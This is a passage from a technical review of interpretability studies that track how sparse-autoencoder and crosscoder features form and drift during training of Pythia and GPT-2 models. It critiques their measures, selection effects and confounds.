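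$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(A_i(t)\big) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(A_{\mathrm{random}}\big)$$

The bar means an average over all pairs in the set, and 25 positions give 300 pairs. Similarity is the cosine between two activation vectors. If the 25 vectors have an average similarity of 0.9 and the random vectors have an average of 0.2, the measure is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

A second version replaces the activation vectors with the lists of feature strengths that the SAE computes from them. The researchers also tried Jaccard similarity for this version, which divides the number of features active at both positions by the number active at either. The trends were the same.

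Token-level features typically scored high from the start. Concept-level features started lower, rose and then levelled off, which matches the three phases. Weak concept-level features often fell between the two. Two-dimensional projections of the activations showed the same contrast for 15 features. Examples for "century" or "Johnny" formed tight clusters at step 0, while those for user authentication were scattered at first and had clustered by step 50,000, about a third of the way through training.

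Most of the curves rose smoothly, and Xu and colleagues conclude that features form gradually. But they plotted training steps on a logarithmic scale, which stretches the early part of the run. A rise between steps 500 and 5,000 would span about a fifth of such a plot but only 3% of training. Many features could therefore form within a small share of the training text.

The first version of the measure does not register a shared rotation as a change in meaning, because rotating the whole activation space leaves the cosine between any two activations unchanged. However, it does not measure what the feature responded to at earlier checkpoints. For example, the 25 final examples for the feature that started with "ignorance" and ended with "Function" all contain "Function", and activations for the same word tend to be similar even in an untrained model. The measure could therefore be high at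 step 0, when the feature still responded to a different word.

The choice of examples also favours the final checkpoint. The 25 positions are the ones that activate the feature most strongly at the end of training, so their activations at that point share a large component. This selection may explain some of the rise. Repeating the analysis with the strongest examples from a middle checkpoint would show how much, and whether features had coherent meanings that later disappeared.

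### Feature collapse in one GPT-2 model

In GPT-2 small, the progress measure fell suddenly to almost zero early in training and then recovered. Xu and colleagues traced the fall to the activations at random positions, whose average similarity had jumped to nearly 1. When all activations point in almost the same direction, a feature's activations can hardly be more similar to each other than random ones are. If random activations have an average similarity of 0.98, the measure cannot exceed 0.02, however well formed the feature is.

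The researchers call this feature collapse. It was severe in only one of the models they tested, and they suggest it may depend on the settings of the training algorithm. Feature collapse resembles the warmup phase that Li and colleagues found in OLMo-2 and Pythia, when representations collapse onto a few dominant directions.

Activation vectors can have a cosine near 1 and still preserve the differences between tokens. Suppose every vector contains the same component of length 7, plus its own component of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the other components. Any two vectors then have a cosine of 49/50, or 0.98, but subtracting the common component would recover the differences. Subtracting the mean from the activations and measuring again would show whether the features had collapsed.

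The collapse also disrupted the chain of SAEs. Xu and colleagues report that features can change abruptly near the collapse because the SAE cannot preserve their properties through it. In such cases, they recommend analysing only the later checkpoints, which still cover most of the training run.

### How the study measures drift

Xu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder vector at every checkpoint and its final decoder vector. Most features drifted substantially and approached their final directions gradually. For individual features, the similarity stayed fairly constant at first, then rose sharply and levelled off. The researchers match these stages to their three phases of feature development.

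Part of this shape is unavoidable, since the curve has to end at 1 and even a random walk would approach its endpoint gradually. The flat start may partly reflect the choice of checkpoints. The first 11 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, when Pythia's learning rate is still rising to its peak, so the model has had little opportunity to change.

These curves show that directions move, but the claim that they keep drifting after features form depends on a separate set of plots. Each plot traces the path of a decoder vector through training and changes from blue to dark red when the feature counts as formed. The vectors keep moving in the dark red stretches. In the 2025 revision, Xu and colleagues call this continued drift counter-intuitive and say that the directions fully stabilise only late in training.

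Neither the early versions nor the revision states in its text how far feature directions drift after the features form. A plot is a poor substitute because it flattens a path through about 1,000 dimensions into two or three, so distances on the page need not match the angles between the vectors. The cosine between each feature's direction when it forms and its direction at the end of training would measure the drift more directly. A typical value of 0.95 would mean that a feature's direction is nearly settled once its meaning is, whereas 0.3 would mean that the direction is still mostly undetermined at that point.

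### When does a feature count as formed?

In the study, a feature is *formed* once it has a meaning that remains stable. A maintained feature counts as formed throughout, while a shifting or grouping feature counts as formed once it reaches its last meaning. The researchers judge a feature's meaning by reading the examples that activate it most strongly.

Half of this result follows from the definition. A feature whose meaning later changes does not yet count as formed, so formed features always keep their meaning. The study therefore can't show how often a meaning that looks settled later changes. Whether the directions also stop moving is still an empirical question.

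It would be surprising if maintained features stopped changing direction after they formed. The feature for "information", for example, counts as formed at step 0, when the model's weights are still random. All later change in its direction therefore counts as drift after formation, including the large changes that turn an untrained network into a language model. This drift is weak evidence about whether learned features are stable.

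Concept-level features are a better test because the model has to learn them. The case for drift would be much stronger if the study reported their movement separately, measuring each one from the checkpoint at which it formed.

Labeling a feature from its strongest examples can also miss changes in meaning. A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 fires about 1,000 times in a million tokens, so the top 25 examples are only about 2.5% of its activations. Many of the weaker activations could change without affecting the label.

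The feature for "firm" suggests how such a change could produce drift. Suppose it first fires equally strongly on every occurrence of the word, and later fires only on the half that refer to companies. Someone who labels it "the word *firm*" would see no change, but the correlation between its early and late firing patterns would be only about 0.71, the square root of one half. If the model represents the two senses by perpendicular vectors of equal length, the early decoder vector would lie roughly halfway between them, and its cosine with the final vector would also be about 0.71.

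In this example, the direction moves because the feature's meaning changes, even though its label stays the same. Some of the drift in the trajectory plots could have the same cause. Comparing full firing patterns over the same period would distinguish drift that reflects a refined meaning from drift that leaves the meaning unchanged.

### Movement that comes from the SAEs

The study measures the directions of SAE features, which can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Starting each SAE from the previous one favours continuity, so the chain may understate an abrupt change in the model, and it can also spread that change over later checkpoints. Suppose a direction in the model turns by 10 degrees between two checkpoints and then stops. If each round of SAE training closes half of the remaining gap, the SAE direction will turn by 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. The later turns would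 look like continued drift, although the model's direction had already stopped changing.

Further training can also move an SAE's directions when the model has not changed. *Retraining Is the Confound*, an anonymous paper released with a set of data and code called *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, tested this by retraining an already trained SAE with the same procedure on activations from the same frozen model. The directions moved, and because the model was frozen, the movement must have come from the retraining. The paper's title presents this as a serious problem for studies that use chains of SAEs.

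That test used checkpoints from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Pretraining from random weights changes a model much more, so retraining the SAE probably accounts for a smaller share of the drift in Pythia, at least early in the run. The share could be larger late in training, when the model changes slowly, and this is also the period that matters most for drift after formation. SAE-Track has no such control, although retraining the SAE several times at a single checkpoint would be a simple way to add one.

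Xu and colleagues ran a different control, following the features in reverse, from late checkpoints to early ones. This tests whether feature directions settle only because each SAE inherits all the training of its predecessors. If so, the directions in a reversed chain would settle as it approached the early checkpoints. They conclude that the convergence is a property of the model's features and not merely an artefact of SAE-Track.

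The control makes it unlikely that the SAE training order created the three-phase pattern. But each SAE in the reversed chain also starts from its neighbour's weights, so it likewise tends to stay close to that neighbour, and retraining can still move its directions. The result is therefore better evidence that directions converge over the whole run than that they drift after a feature has formed.

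Xu and colleagues compare the decoder vectors without first aligning the activation spaces of the two checkpoints, so any rotation shared by all the features also affects the cosines.

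## Crosscoders trained on many Pythia checkpoints at once

A crosscoder replaces the chain of SAEs with a single network that takes the activations of many checkpoints together as input. Ge and colleagues used one to follow features through the training of two Pythia models. Most of the features the models learned began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and lasted for most of the run. The researchers also report that feature directions rotated sharply around step 1,000 and more slowly afterwards.

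The design is well suited to detecting rotation, but it is a poor test of whether a feature's meaning stays constant because it largely assumes this.

### One activation and many decoder vectors

Let aᵗ(x) be a layer's activation vector for token x at checkpoint t. The crosscoder combines the vectors from all the checkpoints to compute one strength for each feature. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own decoder vectors:

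$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_e^{t}\, a^{t}(x) + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{t}(x) = b_d^{t} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{t}$$

Here σ sets weak activations to zero. The strength f_i(x) does not depend on t, so all checkpoints share it, while the decoder vector d_iᵗ can change direction and length from one checkpoint to the next. Each feature also keeps its index, so researchers don't have to match features afterwards. Training minimises

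$$\sum_t \lVert a^{t}(x) - \hat{a}^{t}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i^{t} \rVert\big)$$

where the second term is the activity penalty and Ω grows with the size of a feature's contribution.

An ordinary SAE usually fixes the length of its decoder vectors at 1, but a crosscoder lets this length, called the decoder norm, vary. If a feature isn't useful at some checkpoint, any contribution it makes there increases both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks its decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero. Ge and colleagues therefore interpret the decoder norm as the feature's strength at that checkpoint, and they checked this interpretation with linear probes.

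Only the shape of a feature's norm curve is meaningful, not its height. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reconstruction stays the same if you multiply a feature's strengths by a constant and divide all its decoder vectors by the same constant. Ge and colleagues rescale each curve to a maximum of 1.

The crosscoders were trained on the middle layers of Pythia-160M (layer 6) and Pythia-6.9B (layer 16). The main dictionaries had 98,304 features for the small model, or 128 per dimension of the residual stream, and 32,768 for the large one, or 8 per dimension. Training used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000.

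### Features that exist at the start and features that emerge

Most features followed one of two patterns. *Initialisation features* existed in the untrained network and responded to specific tokens. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then decayed gradually. *Emergent features* mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points, some rising abruptly and others slowly.

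Ge and colleagues measured how long emergent features last by counting the checkpoints at which a feature's decoder norm exceeds 0.3. Most features passed this threshold at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that first appears at step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step. Such a feature can be present at no more than 21 checkpoints (66%), and it has to be present at at least 20 of them to exceed 60%.

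But the training objective may exaggerate this persistence. The reconstruction error is a sum over all checkpoints, so a feature that helps at 20 checkpoints usually lowers it more than a feature that helps at two. With a limited dictionary, the crosscoder is likely to miss some short-lived features.

The two patterns reappeared in two more Pythia-160M models trained from different random starts, and when the crosscoder used a different text collection or half as many checkpoints. A GPT-2 model also had features that rose around step 1,000, but its initialisation features peaked later than Pythia's. Ge and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's position vectors, which dominate the activations at first. The crosscoder's input is scaled to the same average length at every checkpoint, so a large position component makes everything else look small. A decoder norm can therefore rise because the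 feature has grown or because something else in the layer has shrunk.

### The turn at step 1,000

Ge and colleagues compared the directions of each feature's decoder vectors at every pair of checkpoints in Pythia-160M and averaged the results over features. They report that directions before step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular to those after it. The vectors then rotate more gradually, and the final directions still resemble those from just after step 1,000.

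The evidence is a heat map with a colour scale marked from 0.05 to 0.25. These values are projections, not cosines. The projection of one decoder vector onto the direction of another is

$$\lVert d_i^{s} \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between them. A projection of 0.20 implies a cosine of 0.8 if the first vector has length 0.25, but only 0.2 if it has length 1. The heat map therefore can't tell us how far the directions rotated after step 1,000, and the text describes the remaining similarity only as "notable".

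As a rough baseline, a random walk with Pythia's learning-rate schedule would have a cosine of about 0.13 between its positions at step 2,000 and at the end of training. A much higher cosine for the features would suggest that their directions were partly settled by step 2,000. The gradual rotation agrees with the drift that Xu and colleagues found with SAE-Track, but we can't compare the amounts of change without cosines.

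The sharp turn is also hard to interpret. The heat map covers emergent features, whose decoder norms are close to zero before step 1,000, so an early vector's projection onto a later direction must be small whatever the angle between them. Projecting a late vector onto an early direction avoids that problem, but the early direction may mean little because the feature contributed almost nothing to the activations at that point. Two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so we would expect nearly perpendicular directions if the feature didn't exist yet. Much of the apparent turn may therefore be the feature emerging. Initialisation features would provide a better test because they exist before and after step 1,000.

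Separate evidence suggests that the network reorganises at about this time. He and colleagues applied the same crosscoder design to the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final residual stream into next-token predictions. They combined six measures of change, including changes in decoder norm and direction, into a score that peaked between steps 512 and 1,600 in Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B. Simpler measures without a crosscoder showed the largest movement slightly earlier, in the checkpoint interval ending at step 256 or 512.

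Ge and colleagues also looked at how features share the available space. They define the dimensionality of a feature as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

where d̂_i is the decoder vector scaled to length 1. Two perpendicular features have a dimensionality of 1 each. Two equally strong features that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each, since they share a single dimension. The total over all features first fell and then rose around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the layer's dimensions. The researchers suggest that the initialisation features are compressed to make room for the emergent ones.

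### Does the turn coincide with the end of warmup?

Pythia's learning rate rises during warmup until step 1,430 and then declines. The checkpoints around this peak are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the peak and the change in the features coincide as closely as the data can show. Some features are already rising at step 1,000, when the learning rate is about 70% of its peak. These features begin to rise before warmup ends, but the increasing learning rate could still affect when they form.

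He and colleagues tested the effect of warmup on the unembedding matrix by training models with 31 million parameters. Halving warmup from 1,430 steps to 715 left the median step at which features peaked unchanged. This is some evidence against warmup as the cause, but the test was coarse. In the same experiment, a fourfold increase in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix moved the median peak by one checkpoint, from step 128 to 64 or from 64 to 32. Halving warmup only doubles the learning rate during the early steps, so it could have shifted the peak by less than the gap between checkpoints. The peaks also came long before warmup ended in either run. Repeating the experiment with crosscoders on middle-layer activations, and with several warmup lengths, would be more informative.

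Ge and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which the model first learns simple statistics and only then forms most of its features. Early in training, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the loss approached the lowest value possible with those statistics alone. On this account, reducing the loss further requires features that respond to more of the context.

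Some learning of grammar and word meaning starts before the turn, though. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to find directions that encode concepts such as part of speech in Pythia-410M and 1B. They then measured how much of the loss gradient lay along those directions, compared with directions found by probes for random labels. For concepts that sort words into categories, this share mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 in the 1B model. Across all 12 concepts, the first peak usually came at or before the steepest improvement in probe accuracy.

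He and colleagues similarly found that a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural by step 512 in Pythia-6.9B. They used the final layer, whereas Ge and colleagues used a middle one, so the timings are not strictly comparable. Still, step 1,000 is better understood as when many features become strong enough for a crosscoder to detect than as when the model starts to learn what they represent.

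### When different kinds of features appear

In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to identify three kinds of features:

| Kind | What activates it | Number found | Main period of emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | A particular token just before the current one | 230 | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction | The start of a token pair that appeared earlier in the text | 827 | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
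| Context-sensitive | Many tokens within a specific kind of context | 822 | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

An induction feature helps the model continue a repeated sequence. If "Kim Lee" has already appeared in a text, the feature fires on the next "Kim" and raises the probability of "Lee". This requires information about which token followed "Kim" the first time. Previous-token features carry that kind of information, so it makes sense that they form before induction features.

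The late dates for induction features are more surprising. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues found that induction heads, the attention components behind this copying, appear suddenly at roughly 1–2% of training in large models, which would be about steps 1,400 to 2,900 for Pythia. The basic mechanism may form early, and more specialised features may build on it over a much longer period.

The broader claim that complex features emerge later has weaker support. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 to 5, based on the text that activated them most. The correlation between these ratings and the time of peak decoder norm was 0.309. The researchers call this moderate, but timing accounts for only about 10% of the variation in complexity. With 100 features, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. A feature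 can also peak long after it emerges, because it can appear at step 1,000 and keep strengthening until late in training.

### Why constant meaning remains untested

Because all the checkpoints share f_i(x), the crosscoder cannot give a feature one firing pattern early in training and an unrelated one later. It allows only a limited kind of change. He and colleagues explain that in Ge and colleagues' version, a feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its contribution, f_i(x)‖d_iᵗ‖, exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and three tokens have shared strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The table shows the contribution on each token as the decoder norm grows:

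| Shared strength | Norm 0.2 | Norm 0.6 | Norm 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 (off) | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 (off) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 (off) | 0.6 (off) | 1.0 |

The feature fires on more tokens as it strengthens, but the ranking of the tokens never changes. If a feature moved from one meaning to another, the crosscoder would have to either represent it as two features, one fading as the other grew, or fit a single compromise pattern and leave the difference as reconstruction error.

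A crosscoder could hide changes like the one in Xu and colleagues' feature for "firm", which narrowed to companies during training. It might represent this feature as two, one for companies that lasts and one for the other senses that is present only early in training. Each would have a constant pattern, even though the model's use of the direction had changed.

Ge and colleagues examined a related problem, in which the crosscoder splits one concept into several features that are active at different times. In Pythia-160M, for example, three features responded to long passages of repeated text, each during its own part of training. To see how such splits arise, the researchers searched crosscoders of different sizes for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to one of these features. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one active feature for the concept, but the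 total number of features representing it over the course of training grew with the size of the dictionary.

Ge and colleagues describe such splits as rare and mostly confined to features that fire often. They also cite the long lifetimes of most features as evidence that the crosscoder aligns them successfully. This is reasonable evidence that the crosscoder doesn't routinely lose track of features, but it doesn't show that firing patterns stay the same. They suggest that the splits come from subtle changes in what activates a feature. A smaller dictionary may merge the slightly different versions. The search would also miss a feature that changed both its meaning and its direction, because the two versions would not have similar decoder vectors.

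A direct test would compute each feature's strength from one checkpoint at a time and correlate the resulting firing patterns.

### Which features a task depends on

A feature can have a large decoder norm without affecting the model's answers on a given task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured how much features affect subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer "the farmer is" to "the farmer are". They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each, using two or three checkpoints at a time.

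The checkpoints chosen for Pythia-1B are labelled 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. *Pythia* (2023) reports about 2.1 million tokens per training step. If we round that to 2 million, the labels match the public checkpoints at steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. The main comparison therefore includes one checkpoint before the turn, one soon after it and the final model. Accuracy rose from near chance at step 64 to above 90% by step 2,000 and then stayed roughly level.

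Bayazit and colleagues score each answer by m, the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the correct one. The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when they set the feature to zero, so it is positive if the feature supports the correct answer. They estimate this from gradients, because removing thousands of features one by one would be slow. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

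$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{t} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{t}|}{\sum_s |\mathrm{IE}_i^{s}|}$$

Feature 1067 responds to the word ending "-ans", as in "vans". Its published values are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Invented probabilities can illustrate how such values arise. If the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.20 at step 512, m is −1.10. If removing the feature changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.33, m becomes −0.31 and the indirect effect is 0.79. If the effects at the later checkpoints are 0.49 and 0.22, the total is 1.50, and dividing each effect by this total gives the published values.

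The shares omit the size of the effects, so they would be the same if all three effects were ten times smaller. They also omit the sign, because they use absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts equally at another looks stable. And because Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero, effects of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.09 would become shares of 0, 1 and 0.

They checked the measure by removing the most important features one at a time. In Pythia-1B, the measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the equivalent ratio of decoder norms. The correlation with indirect effect is high partly because indirect effect is designed to estimate the result of removal. Decoder norm, which Ge and colleagues used to measure a feature's strength, seems to be a useful but imperfect guide to the feature's importance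 for a task.

### Changes after accuracy levels off

The features that mattered for agreement changed considerably during training. The table shows the relative indirect effects of some of them in Pythia-1B:

| What the feature responds to | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
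| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Multi-word nouns | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model shifts from features that detect particular tokens to features that detect broader grammatical categories, and that this shift continues after accuracy has levelled off. The model comes to rely on different features for the same task. The individual features do not broaden, since a crosscoder gives each one a firing pattern shared across checkpoints.

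The move towards broader categories is clearest between steps 512 and 2,000, while accuracy is still rising. By step 2,000, the model already depended on a feature for both regular and irregular plural nouns. Some features that became important later were broad, such as those for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, but others responded to first names or line breaks, which are hardly more abstract than plural nouns. The results are better evidence that the model kept changing how it performs the task than that its features became steadily more abstract.

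The researchers also relied on judgement to label each feature from the text that most activated it, though they did so without seeing the relative indirect effects, which reduces the risk of bias. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at step 512 but by 0.54 at the final checkpoint, so the account of the fully trained model is the least complete.

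BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, offers evidence of late broadening that depends less on labels. Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects on agreement in each language and counted how many the languages shared. Performance was similar after 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but the overlap was much larger at the later checkpoint, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The model apparently replaced some language-specific features with shared ones after its accuracy stopped improving. Hindi overlapped less with the other languages, and most of the features it did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

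## About fifty persistent features in two Pythia models

Stecher and colleagues (May 2026) measured firing patterns and directions separately in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which avoided the crosscoder's assumption that a feature's meaning stays constant. They found about fifty features in each model that lasted for most of training. By step 1,000, around when Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form, the firing patterns of these features were close to their final form, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones.

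The evidence that directions keep changing is fairly good, although retraining the SAEs probably adds to the movement. The evidence that firing patterns settle early is weaker, because the researchers selected features whose firing patterns were stable.

### How the study follows a feature

The study uses a fresh SAE for each combination of seven checkpoints and four layers, for a total of 28 per model. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as active if it fires on at least 0.5% of a fixed text sample. They match features between neighbouring checkpoints by firing pattern alone, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5.

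A *persistent feature*, which the paper calls a carrier, is one whose chain of matches is stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Layers studied (numbered from 0) | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 4, 11, 17, 23 |
| Persistent features | 51 | 49 |
| Share of these present by step 1,000 | 73% | 59% |
| Survival to the end, broadest quarter of features new at step 1,000 | 43% | 38% |
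| Survival to the end, narrowest quarter | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A broad feature is one that fires in many different places in the text. The difference in survival is very large in both models.

The 0.5% cut-off excludes many ordinary features. In the GPT-2 SAEs of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, even the features that reappeared reliably across random starts fired on only 0.44% of tokens on average. The Pythia study therefore provides little evidence about rare features.

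The SAEs also had little training. Each has 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream, or 49,152 in the smaller model, but the standard training run used only 128,000 tokens, compared with 15 million for most of Xu and colleagues' SAEs. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with more training and with other random starts. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12% across starts, though a similar count doesn't show that the same features persisted.

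### Separate curves for firing and direction

The main curves compare each persistent feature with its final state, but the researchers also compared neighbouring checkpoints. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the change in firing patterns had fallen to within 5% of its late-training level by step 1,000, while the change in directions kept shrinking until the end of training. They propose that the first 1% of training largely determines what a persistent feature responds to, and that the rest of training adjusts its direction.

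The level at which the firing curve flattened needs a baseline, because two SAEs trained on the same frozen model would also produce slightly different firing patterns. If most of the remaining difference comes from retraining the SAEs, the curve would be flat even while the model's own features were still changing by smaller amounts.

The low similarity between early and final directions is what we would expect unless something held the directions in place, because almost all of the training updates came after step 1,000. A random walk with Pythia's learning-rate schedule would have a cosine of only about 0.05 between its positions at step 1,000 and at the end of training, which is hardly more than two unrelated directions would have by chance.

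Linear probes offer some independent support for the gap between the curves. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and named entities, on ten runs each of five Pythia sizes. The probes' scores improved rapidly until about step 10,000 and then stayed fairly level on most tasks, except in the smallest models. The angle between the probes' directions at neighbouring checkpoints kept falling until the end of training, when it was still around 20 degrees. Here, too, the information became available before its direction settled, and the study did not select features by firing pattern. But the probes' scores took about ten times as many steps to level off as Stecher and colleagues' firing patterns did, and some of the final angle may come from training a new probe at each checkpoint.

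### What the selection builds in

The study selects features by how stable their firing patterns are and then reports that those patterns are stable. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose a subgroup and to draw conclusions about it.

Suppose that between two checkpoints half of all features keep nearly the same firing pattern, with a correlation of 0.9, while the other half switch to unrelated tokens, with a correlation of 0. The average over all features is 0.45. A matching threshold of 0.5 removes the second half, so the average over the matched features is 0.9. If the researchers had matched features by direction instead, the matching would have made directions look stable, while firing patterns would have been free to change.

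However, selection does not guarantee all of this stability, because a feature could barely pass the threshold at every comparison and still change almost completely over the run. If the changes were independent, five successive correlations of 0.5 would leave a correlation of only about 0.03 between the first and last versions of the feature. A firing pattern already close to its final form at step 1,000 is therefore more stable than the matching rule requires. A better test would take a random sample of features at step 1,000 and report the best later match for each, including matches below 0.5.

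The selection may also have affected the direction curve. The main definition mentions only matching and activity, but an appendix caption lists a "monotonically sharpening decoder" among the criteria. If the researchers required each direction to approach its final value steadily, they partly selected for gradual convergence.

The early dates are also partly built in. A feature that lasts until the end of training has to appear by step 40,000 to be present at four checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues argue that stricter definitions strengthen the evidence for early formation in Pythia-160M:

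| Checkpoints required | Persistent features | Present by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 6 | 51 | 73% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 43 | 86% |
| All 6 | 37 | 100% |

But step 1,000 is the first of the six checkpoints, so a feature present at all six must be present at step 1,000. The early group contains 37 features in every row. Tightening the definition removes only features that appeared later, so the percentage would rise whatever the model had learned.

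A similar problem affects the finding that features emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Only one pair of checkpoints, steps 0 and 1,000, lies within that period. Later pairs are 9,000 to 40,000 steps apart. If a comparison across 40,000 steps found the same number of changes as the one across 1,000, the rate per step would be 40 times lower. The longer comparison would also miss any feature that appeared and vanished between its two checkpoints.

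About a third of the persistent features found at step 1,000 were already weakly active at step 0. Stecher and colleagues infer that early training strengthens existing structure instead of building these features from nothing. That may be right, but the model need not have learned that structure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised Pythia models often scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as SAEs trained on the finished models.

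### Do most early features really die?

Most features that are new at step 1,000 have no match at the end of training. Even if the two middle quarters survived as often as the broadest quarter, only about 32% of the new features in Pythia-160M would last. But a newly trained SAE can miss a feature the model still has. He et al. chose a crosscoder for their study because they consider matching separately trained SAEs error-prone.

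This effect could be large. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the finished Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random starts. Only 42% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. If the two SAEs had come from different checkpoints, the same result would suggest that 58% of the features had disappeared.

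That figure is only a rough baseline for Stecher and colleagues' study. Paulo and Belrose required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors, and features with different vectors can still have similar firing patterns. But they trained their SAEs on 8 billion tokens and found that longer training increased the overlap, so SAEs trained on 128,000 tokens may well agree less.

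Such failures can add up because a feature has to pass five comparisons between step 1,000 and the end. If every feature had an independent 80% chance of reappearing each time, only 33% would survive in a frozen model. If the chance were 42%, 1.3% would. But the chances are not independent, since some features reappear almost every time and others almost never. In the main GPT-2 experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which compared 96 SAEs, about 52% of features had a counterpart in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had one in 5% or fewer. Survival in a frozen model could therefore be much higher than this calculation gives. Stecher and colleagues would need to match several SAEs from one checkpoint to measure it.

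The same work offers a rival explanation for why broad features survive. Features that reappear across random starts fire more than twice as often, on average, as those that don't, so a broad feature may last through the checkpoints because each new SAE is likely to find it again. The activity threshold also favors broad features, since a feature that fires on 5% of tokens can lose nine-tenths of its firing and still count as active, while one that fires on 0.6% can lose only a sixth.

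SAE randomness has more trouble explaining how the persistent features in Pythia-160M are spread over the layers:

| Layer | Active features at step 1,000 | Persistent features | Persistent features already present at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 821 | 29 | 22 |
| 5 | 789 | 16 | 11 |
| 8 | 830 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 758 | 0 | 0 |

The layers start with similar numbers of active features, but fewer persist in each successive layer, which fits bottom-up convergence. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between SAEs trained from different random starts was nearly constant across a model's middle layers, so poorer SAE agreement probably doesn't explain the fall from layer 2 to layer 8. But the evidence comes from four layers of one small model, and the last layer changed in an unusual way late in training.

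### Predicting which features will last

The researchers also tested whether they could predict which features would persist, by fitting a logistic regression to six properties of each feature's activity at step 1,000. It reached an AUC of 0.80 in Pythia-160M and 0.83 in Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that the regression ranks a random persistent feature above a random non-persistent one 80% of the time. The AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.74 to 0.79, on a layer left out of the fitting.

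Picking out individual features is much harder because persistent ones are rare. At step 1,000, Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features, of which 37 persisted. Of the 37 features the predictor ranked highest, only 4 persisted, a precision of 10.8%, compared with 1.2% for random selection. The top 370 contained only about 17 of the 37 persistent ones.

Most of the predictive power came from how broadly a feature fired and how many narrower features fired within the same contexts. Broad features are also more likely to pass the activity threshold and reappear in a new SAE. Early firing patterns therefore do predict later survival, but some of that predictive power may come from the SAEs and the selection rule.

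### Deleting features and restoring their old directions

To test how much the persistent features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed them from all the layers at once and measured the rise in the model's loss. In Pythia-160M, this raised the loss about 91 times as much as removing the same number of features from outside the group and its hierarchy. Removing features one at a time showed no such difference. The average rise in loss per token on which a feature fired was about the same for broad and narrow features.

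The comparison matched the groups by number of features, but not by how often or how strongly they fired. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* made a stricter comparison at a single checkpoint, removing four unstable features for every stable one to allow for their lower firing rates. Removing the stable features still did far more damage. So features that an SAE can reliably find again tend to matter more to the model's performance, whatever their history during training, and this alone might make persistent features look important.

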